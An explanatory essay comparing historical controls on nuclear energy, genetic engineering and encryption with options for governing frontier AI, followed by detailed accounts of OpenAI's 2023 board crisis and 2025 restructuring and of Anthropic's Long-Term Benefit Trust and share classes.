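Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that victims can count on quick payment, partly because reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. When a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers quickly gave money to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But no American accident has led to claims anywhere near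 the cap. In the model of Hart and colleagues, private owners ignore some of the harm they cause. Congress deliberately relieved reactor owners of liability for some of that harm, because otherwise they would not have invested.

The US government gave up its monopoly on owning nuclear fuel in 1964. Companies could buy it immediately, and power companies would have to own theirs after June 1973, according to the *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965). The Commission expected this to save the government three or four billion dollars of investment by 1980. But the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) kept the government's power to regulate the material and its export. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson said that companies could own the fuel while the government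 kept the necessary control over it.

| | Under the 1946 Act | After the 1964 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | Government property | Private ownership under licence |
| Power reactors | No commercial plants | Companies build and run them under licence |
| Enrichment plants | Government property | Government plants, which could enrich private uranium for a fee from 1969 |
| Cost of accidents | No special scheme | Capped for companies, with Congress deciding on the rest |
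| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only |

The US government never shared control of nuclear weapons with companies, though it changed which part of the government held them. Truman left almost the whole stockpile with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission because he feared the military would use it too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly all the weapons but still needed the president's authority to use them, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

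The control of civilian nuclear power resembles the best arrangement in the earlier worked example, private ownership with an outside veto. Whether this arrangement was worthwhile depends on how much innovation the oversight prevented. In 1962 the Commission predicted that nuclear plants might provide up to half of the country's generating capacity by 2000, but they provided roughly an eighth. People still disagree about how much of the shortfall to blame on regulation and how much on high building costs and cheap coal and gas.

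### The plan for an international owner

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a report by advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The advisers did not believe that inspections alone could prevent a nuclear arms race. If a country had its own enrichment plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to guess at its intentions, and its government could seize the plants and start making bombs at any time.

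They proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work under licence. Inspectors would have a much easier job, because any uranium mine outside the authority's control would itself be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would also have the means to build a bomb.

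The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and said the United States would give up its bombs only after the new system was working. The Soviet government wanted every country to ban and destroy its bombs first. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

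*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, too much secrecy, and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines to outsiders while the United States still had the bomb.

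The domestic law cannot have helped the UN negotiations. It prohibited sharing even industrial nuclear information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, though it also provided that any future international agreement would override it. Truman had been discussing the bill in February and signed it on 1 August, about seven weeks after Baruch's speech, although *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the American nuclear weapons plant Y-12, describes the law as something the United States turned to while the UN commission was failing.

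Governments eventually created an international inspector, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957, after Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. The agency promotes peaceful uses, sets safety standards, and checks that countries have not diverted civilian material to weapons, but it does not run mines or power stations. By the end of 1964, eleven countries had agreed to let it check the material the United States supplied, and it had made its first such inspection of an American power reactor, at Rowe in Massachusetts.

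Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. The IAEA cannot force a country to comply, but it can report a violation to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the vetoes that Baruch wanted to remove. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

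### Genetic engineering and the power of the funder

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some of them worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues did so.

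The following February, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the research, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. These ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to put off a few experiments they considered too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

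In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. Institutions that took NIH money for such research had to follow them or risk losing it. Private companies could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law that applied to both universities and companies.

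The NIH could control the field because most of the relevant scientists depended on its money. Few laboratories had the skills, and nobody yet had a product to sell, so the pause of about seven months cost no company any revenue. However, genetic engineering did not need a scarce material, so the NIH had little control over anyone who could pay for their own research, as the first biotechnology companies soon could. By then the experiments had turned out to be less dangerous than many scientists had feared, and the NIH was relaxing its rules. We therefore don't know how well the arrangement would have worked for a technology that was both profitable and as dangerous as people first thought.

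The US government still relies heavily on funding to control research on dangerous pathogens. In 2014 it paused grants for some experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader pause on federal money for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, until officials wrote a new policy. Half a century after the NIH guidelines, the main gap was still research without federal funding. Trump also told officials to develop a strategy for such research and to propose legislation where the government lacked the authority to control it.

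One law, passed in 2002, binds everyone. Any laboratory that holds a pathogen or toxin on an official list, such as anthrax or Ebola, must register with the government, and people with access to it must pass a security check. These controls rely on laboratories having to keep a physical sample, so they work less well now that companies can make DNA to order from a published genetic sequence.

### Encryption and the problem of copies

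Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were armed forces, diplomats and spies, and the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon that nobody could export without a licence. By the early 1990s banks and internet companies wanted it too, and a programmer could write encryption software at home.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules covered software but not books, so supporters printed the program's source code as a book and exported it legally.

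The Clinton administration also tried to shape the market by promoting the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but government agencies would keep copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in with legal permission. Few people outside the government wanted to buy a telephone with the chip, and in 1994 a researcher showed that users could defeat the key-sharing feature. In 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a technical review, and largely stopped trying to control the technology.

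Encryption lacked almost all the conditions that had made nuclear control possible. The government was a large customer, but it no longer dominated the market. Software could be copied for free, and foreign programmers could write their own. American companies complained, with good reason, that export rules mainly sent their customers to foreign competitors.

### How AI compares

| | Nuclear energy, 1946 | Genetic engineering, 1975 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
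|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | None | None | Advanced chips and data centres |
| Dominant buyer or funder | US government | Largely the NIH | None | None |
| Few builders | Yes | A limited number of laboratories | No | Yes, at the frontier |
| Existing market | None | None | Growing quickly | Very large |

The strongest reason to compare AI with nuclear energy is that both depend on specialised physical inputs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the AI supply chain is in some ways more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need a data centre using five gigawatts, about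 as much as a city of a million people. A company could hardly hide a data centre that large, and a regulator would need to watch perhaps five to ten companies.

But a finished model is a file, so a thief who steals its weights can copy them as often as he likes, which he couldn't do with a bomb's plutonium. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the level of security that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state. Some companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can reliably recall them afterwards. Governments that tried to restrict those models would be in much the same position as the officials who tried to stop PGP.

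Controlling chips still helps after a model is stolen or leaked, because the model cannot run without them. A criminal with a stolen model and a few computers might cause serious damage through hacking, but he could not run the millions of AI workers in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios, which would need a large part of a leading company's data centres. Controlling chips is therefore a better safeguard against someone using AI to seize power than against small-scale misuse. It would be much less effective if developers found ways to train powerful models on far fewer chips, or to spread training across many small sites. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less persuasive in that case.

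Secrecy would probably delay rivals less than its supporters hope. Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime atomic bomb project despite its extremely strict security. Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

The biggest difference from nuclear technology in 1946 is that AI already has a market. Congress took over a nuclear programme that taxpayers had already paid for. To nationalise AI companies today, the US government would have to pay their shareholders just compensation under the Constitution, which could mean more than $1 trillion for Anthropic alone. The companies also employ most of the people who know how to build frontier models, and their customers already depend on those models. The state transferred nuclear technology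 to private companies over 18 years, deciding what to release and when. With AI, it would have to take control from powerful private owners against their wishes.

Partial control would be easier. The 1964 law let companies own a dangerous material while the government decided who could hold it and what they could do with it. A licence for large training runs would work similarly, without anyone having to buy out the shareholders. It would have to apply before or during training, or at least before release, since a licence can do little about copies already in circulation.

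### Who draws the nuclear comparison, and who rejects it

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international body like the IAEA for the most advanced AI, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations backed the idea soon afterwards. Academic proposals are more detailed. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a practical reason to join. O'Keefe, whose work Hatz also reviews, bases a similar plan on Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology, with rich countries sharing the benefits of AI and limiting access to chips for countries that stay outside. Emery-Xu and colleagues go furthest by reviving the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, though they admit that it has no modern precedent and would require countries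 to give up a lot of sovereignty.

Critics mostly argue that the technologies are too different. Hatz lists their reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Chesterman similarly notes that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. He adds that organisations like the United Nations are poorly suited to including private companies, and often strongly opposed to it. Chesterman himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, so he is not hostile to the comparison.

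AI's wide use makes it hopeless to license every application, but it is a weaker objection to licensing the few companies that train frontier models. Detection is a harder problem. Baker thinks inspectors could manage it if they concentrated on chips and developed the right methods in advance, but Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to find than radioactive material because they give off no radiation. Disagreement about how dangerous AI is may be the most difficult obstacle. After Hiroshima it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, but many informed people still doubt that AI could do anything comparable.

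Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because a failed policy can be as instructive as a successful one and the proposals of 1946 make ambitious ideas easier to discuss today. Her evidence for this is a little one-sided, since she reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, which were unlikely to include writers who see no value in the comparison.

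The Baruch Plan is still relevant because, under most of the chip proposals, a US-led group of rich countries that controls the supply would offer everyone else access in return for inspections. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China is already the main target of American chip controls, so it would have much the same reason to distrust such an offer as the Soviet Union had in 1946.

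## OpenAI: from a nonprofit board to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders tried to keep powerful AI out of investors' control without involving a government. In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could buy OpenAI or demand a profit from it. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

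The founders soon ran short of money. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but tax filings show that OpenAI had received only $133 million by 2021. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while its rival DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, had total expenses of $442 million. Early in 2018 Musk proposed to take control, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

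### The capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares of its future profits to investors and employees. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. Most of the nonprofit's directors could not hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on some decisions where they had a conflict of interest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion by 2022, then promised $10 billion in January 2023, all for a non-voting minority stake.

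OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If her stake earned $4 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $3 billion.

The cap could also make investors more cautious. Suppose this investor's stake will earn $1 billion if OpenAI takes time to test a model, while releasing the model immediately gives an even chance of $4 billion or nothing. Without a cap, immediate release would earn her $2 billion on average, so she would prefer it. With the cap, it would earn her only $500 million on average, so she would rather wait. But the cap makes no difference when every likely outcome is below it, and 100-fold returns are very rare. OpenAI said that later investors would have lower caps, but it never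 published the details.

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, went further. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It also promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Separately, OpenAI reserved the governance of AGI for its nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not include AGI.

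### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without a meeting or advance warning. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, who had no shareholders to appeal to.

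- Friday 17 November: Around noon in California, the board told Altman on a video call that it had fired him. Microsoft had little warning. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but let the deadline pass.
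- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic turned down talks that could have led to a merger of the two companies. Murati wanted to rehire Altman, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft gave Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.
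- Tuesday 21 November: The two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board, made up of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it could not stop employees from leaving. California does not enforce most contracts that prevent workers from joining a competitor. Microsoft could not outvote the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire the people who knew how to use it. The employees also had money at stake, because the firing endangered a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Investors had no vote under the 2019 structure, but OpenAI paid employees partly in shares, so employees had some of the same interests as investors.

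The directors could have refused to resign, but they would then have controlled a nearly empty company while most of its researchers continued their work at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to put humanity first. So even a board that cared only about OpenAI's mission had a reason to give in.

Still, this doesn't prove that a nonprofit can never control an AI company. The board hardly explained its decision to the staff, and its interim chief executive disagreed with it. Better-prepared directors might have kept enough support to prevail.

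### Why the board fired Altman

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples. An internal memo said that he had not been dismissed for malfeasance. According to one rumour, the board had been alarmed by Q*, a secret project that could reportedly solve mathematics problems at primary-school level.

Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported psychological abuse. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board about 70 pages of messages and documents accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

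The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he became a director again. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check the lawyers' reasoning. The conclusion leaves open whether the old board was justified in firing Altman, since conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it. Sutskever also had a personal reason to want Altman gone, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's role a month before the firing.

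People still disagree about whether safety, honesty or personal conflict mattered most in Altman's firing. But part-time directors get most of their information from the chief executive, so if Toner is right that the board could not trust what Altman told it about safety, it could not do its job under the nonprofit structure.

### The plan to separate the nonprofit from the company

OpenAI soon needed more money than the capped-profit company could easily raise. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion. Investors including SoftBank and Thrive Capital later promised funding that depended partly on a restructuring, as Fortune (2025) reported. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would hand the corporation control of the business in return for shares, and would fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

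Former employees, charities and labour leaders objected. A campaign called Not For Private Gain argued in an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the plan was illegal. The campaign said that the nonprofit's control over AGI was the main way it could pursue its mission, and that no amount of money for hospitals or schools could replace that control. OpenAI's leaders replied that the company needed the investment and that the change would serve the mission better. OpenAI's lawyers told California in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a separate petition from charities and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions".

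On 5 May 2025, under pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because they oversee charities and can sue if directors misuse charitable assets. Negotiations over the revised plan lasted until late October, when Delaware announced that it would not object and California signed an agreement with OpenAI.

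The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Under the terms published by the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its financial stake.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board alone |
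| Removing a director | The foundation's board, or two-thirds of shareholders' votes |
| Stopping a model's release on safety grounds | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can do so even if the company's own rules would allow release |
| Changing the mission, selling the company or letting other shares elect directors | The company, with the foundation's written approval |
| Products, prices and lobbying | The company's board and executives |

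The attorneys general also required OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas the Delaware statute would normally require them to balance it against shareholders' interests. The company must also report on its progress every year to the public, not only to its stockholders.

The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a serious reduction in its Class N rights. The agreement does not give the attorney general an explicit veto, but he can go to court. The agreement also leaves the foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares.

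The shareholders' power to remove directors comes from the company's certificate of incorporation. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months without the foundation's agreement. Such a vote would be hard to win. If the foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, the fraction of all other shares needed would be

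(2/3) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.90.

The foundation would then choose the replacement. But directors who know that shareholders could remove them may become more careful about offending them.

### Who owns OpenAI, and what the nonprofit gave up

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47% (OpenAI's *Our structure*). Figures from 2026 are 22.5% for the foundation, 23.3% for Microsoft and 54.2% for everyone else. These are less certain, because OpenAI's account gives only the percentages at closing, but they are plausible. The foundation's and Microsoft's stakes each shrank by about 14%, as they would if OpenAI sold new shares to other investors, and it did raise money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. At that valuation, the foundation's 22.5% would be worth about $192 billion,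 compared with $130 billion for its stake at closing.

The foundation lost its claim to profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain, using a press report from 2023, puts the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2%, plus everything above the caps. Let *C* be the most that the caps allowed OpenAI to pay out before the nonprofit took everything else, and let *V* be the total it eventually pays out. Once *V* exceeds *C*, the old terms would have given the nonprofit roughly

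0.02*C* + (*V* − *C*),

while a 26% stake gives it 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* is about 1.32*C*. Below that, the nonprofit is better off under the new terms. If OpenAI paid out five times *C*, the nonprofit would have received about 80% of the total under the old terms and would get 26% under the new ones. The cap was meant for exactly this kind of extreme success.

The calculation leaves out a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the valuation at closing would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, and more if it had issued new shares. OpenAI says the warrant and the 26% stake position the foundation to become the largest long-term beneficiary of its success. Critics cannot check this because OpenAI has published neither the old caps nor the full terms of the warrant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued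 that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards the foundation for moving fast.

The October 2025 agreement made Microsoft's position more secure. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025) and other reports. It lost its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from it. Microsoft's broader rights to OpenAI's technology no longer excluded AGI, so the foundation could no longer use that exclusion to keep AGI off the market. In April 2026 the companies removed the AGI clause from their agreement.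 Microsoft still cannot appoint any of OpenAI's directors, but it had great influence in 2023 without appointing any.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a business for private profit, and Microsoft of helping them. By the trial in spring 2026, he wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman from the board. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had made a binding promise to keep OpenAI purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI cost too much to develop on donations.

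On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found, in an advisory verdict, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case. For the suit to be timely, any harm had to have occurred after a cut-off date between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). The jury found that any harm had occurred earlier, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments (International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026)).

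Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also appealed to that court in a separate case about trade secrets. For now, the two attorneys general are best placed to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose, though they are elected by voters in only two US states.

### The postponed stock-market listing

OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed for a listing, but said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed reports that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing work on safety and alignment (getting AI to act as its developers intend), according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised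 moment to go public", as *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported.

Both explanations may be true. In November Brockman said that OpenAI would probably be ready to list in 2027, and UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026) adds that the company had stepped up its private fundraising. *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026) reports that annualised revenue had grown by 70% in one quarter. By waiting, OpenAI avoids having a daily share price, but it still has to persuade investors to provide money.

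Listing OpenAI's shares on a stock exchange would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public purpose. The stake they need under the Delaware statute would fall from about $17 billion of shares, at the March 2026 valuation, to $2 million. A listing would not in itself end the foundation's power to appoint directors.

### Whether the foundation really has control

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* calls the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The foundation chooses every director, can stop a dangerous model, and cannot lose these rights without its own consent. The campaign Not For Private Gain believes the attorneys general could step in if the foundation's directors let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. It calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though it still thinks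 the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's purpose.

Critics, however, considered the deal full of holes, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The biggest weakness is that the same people sit on both boards. In April 2026 every foundation director except Zico Kolter was also a director of the company. Kolter chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The agreements required a second foundation director who was not on the company's board by late October 2026. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps choose the directors who supervise him as chief executive. Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their duties, but training cannot remove the conflict of interest. If these directors mainly care about the company, the foundation's special shares will protect them from Microsoft and other large shareholders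 without doing much for the public.

The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's success. At the March 2026 valuation, a delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $19 billion. The safety committee is not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer foundation would do more for humanity. OpenAI has not published a September 2024 document that partly defines the committee's powers, which makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the committee uses them.

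The foundation therefore has legal control, but that control depends heavily on directors who also run the business. The events of 2023 do not show that a safety veto would fail in the same way, because employees who would resign to save a popular chief executive might well accept a three-month delay to one model. A stronger test would come if the committee blocked a release that executives and staff wanted. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026 was a weaker test, because its own researchers had raised the concerns.

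## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

While OpenAI's board was losing its fight with Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter. At Anthropic, they gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to appoint some of its directors.

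The Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, allowing the public to buy shares. By then the founders had obtained a majority of the general shareholder vote, so the trust and the founders share power over the company, and public investors have very little.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of stock (Lichtenberg; NDTV Profit). The "general vote" in the table covers three board seats and most other matters shareholders vote on.

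| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary investors | Yes | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
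| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts for each vote so that it always comes to 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If there are *A* Class A votes, the Class F share is worth

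(0.501 / 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004*A*.

Anthropic can therefore issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' control. The founders can also give away nearly all their own shares without losing control, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. Under ordinary multi-class shares, they would lose control by donating that much. The founder in the earlier example, who held 51% of the votes with 5% of the company, would fall to about 17% of the votes after giving away four-fifths of her shares, if the donated shares then carried one vote each. Lichtenberg reports that an Anthropic founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share.

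Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest outside investors from voting. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If every share had one vote, Amazon would outvote the seven founders, who together own about 13%. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, into its Public Benefit Fund.

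### A vote in numbers

Press accounts put each founder's ordinary shares at about 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote the same way, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%,

which leaves 38.7% for everyone else. The amended prospectus lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion each, or $141 billion in total. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the value of all outstanding shares at that price at about $1.1 trillion. The founders therefore have 61% of the general vote with roughly 13% of the economic rights.

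The founders do not need to be unanimous, because each has one vote inside Founder LLC and a majority normally decides how to use the whole Class F share. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders vote on a proposed merger that every outside investor opposes:

| How the founders vote | For the merger | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| All seven in favour | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| Four in favour, three against | 56.5% | 43.5% |
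| Three in favour, three against, one abstaining | 9.8% | 88.6% |

If four founders are in favour, the Class F share adds its full 50.1% to their own 6.4%, and the merger passes even if the other three founders and every other shareholder oppose it. Amodei needs the support of three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board.

The last row shows what happens if the founders cannot reach a majority. The Class F share's votes are then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, provided enough shareholders take part. This gives public investors real power. Libnanews adds that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority.

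### The board seats the founders cannot fill

Even a shareholder with 100% of the general vote could elect only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four with its Class T share, which has no vote on ordinary shareholder matters. Zinner writes that the listing added to the founders' power without replacing the trust's majority on the board.

The trust cannot itself fire the chief executive, as NDTV Profit notes, and it does not run the company. To stop the release of a dangerous model, it would have to work through the board:

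1. The trustees, who also advise the board, tell the directors that they think the release is wrong.
2. The four directors elected by the trust vote against the release. They outnumber the other three and can overrule or dismiss the chief executive.
3. If any of the four refuses, the trust removes that director and elects another.

If just one of the four sided with the founders' three directors, there would be a majority for release. Once elected, the directors have their own legal duties to the company. They are not the trust's employees, and they may sincerely conclude that the trustees are wrong.

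According to Zinner, the trust's choice for one of its four seats also needs approval. Without that approval, the trust would have only three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the founders. A board tied three to three could not overrule a chief executive who already had authority to release the model.

OpenAI's foundation can stop a release faster because its safety committee can do so directly. Anthropic's trustees depend more on others to carry out their wishes but, unlike OpenAI's foundation, would lose no money by delaying a model.

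### How the trust gained a majority, and who chooses the trustees

Anthropic created the Class T stock when it closed a funding round in 2023, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The stock at first gave the trust one of five board seats. That number was to rise to two and then three over time or when the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A charter in force since February 2026 gives the trust four of seven seats. Two months later, an appointment gave directors elected by the trust a majority for the first time, according to Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026).

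Before the listing, investors did not know whether the trust would survive it. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) considered this one of the main unknowns about Anthropic's governance. The trust survived, but it had held a majority for only seven months when Anthropic went public, and there is no public record of it using that majority against the founders.

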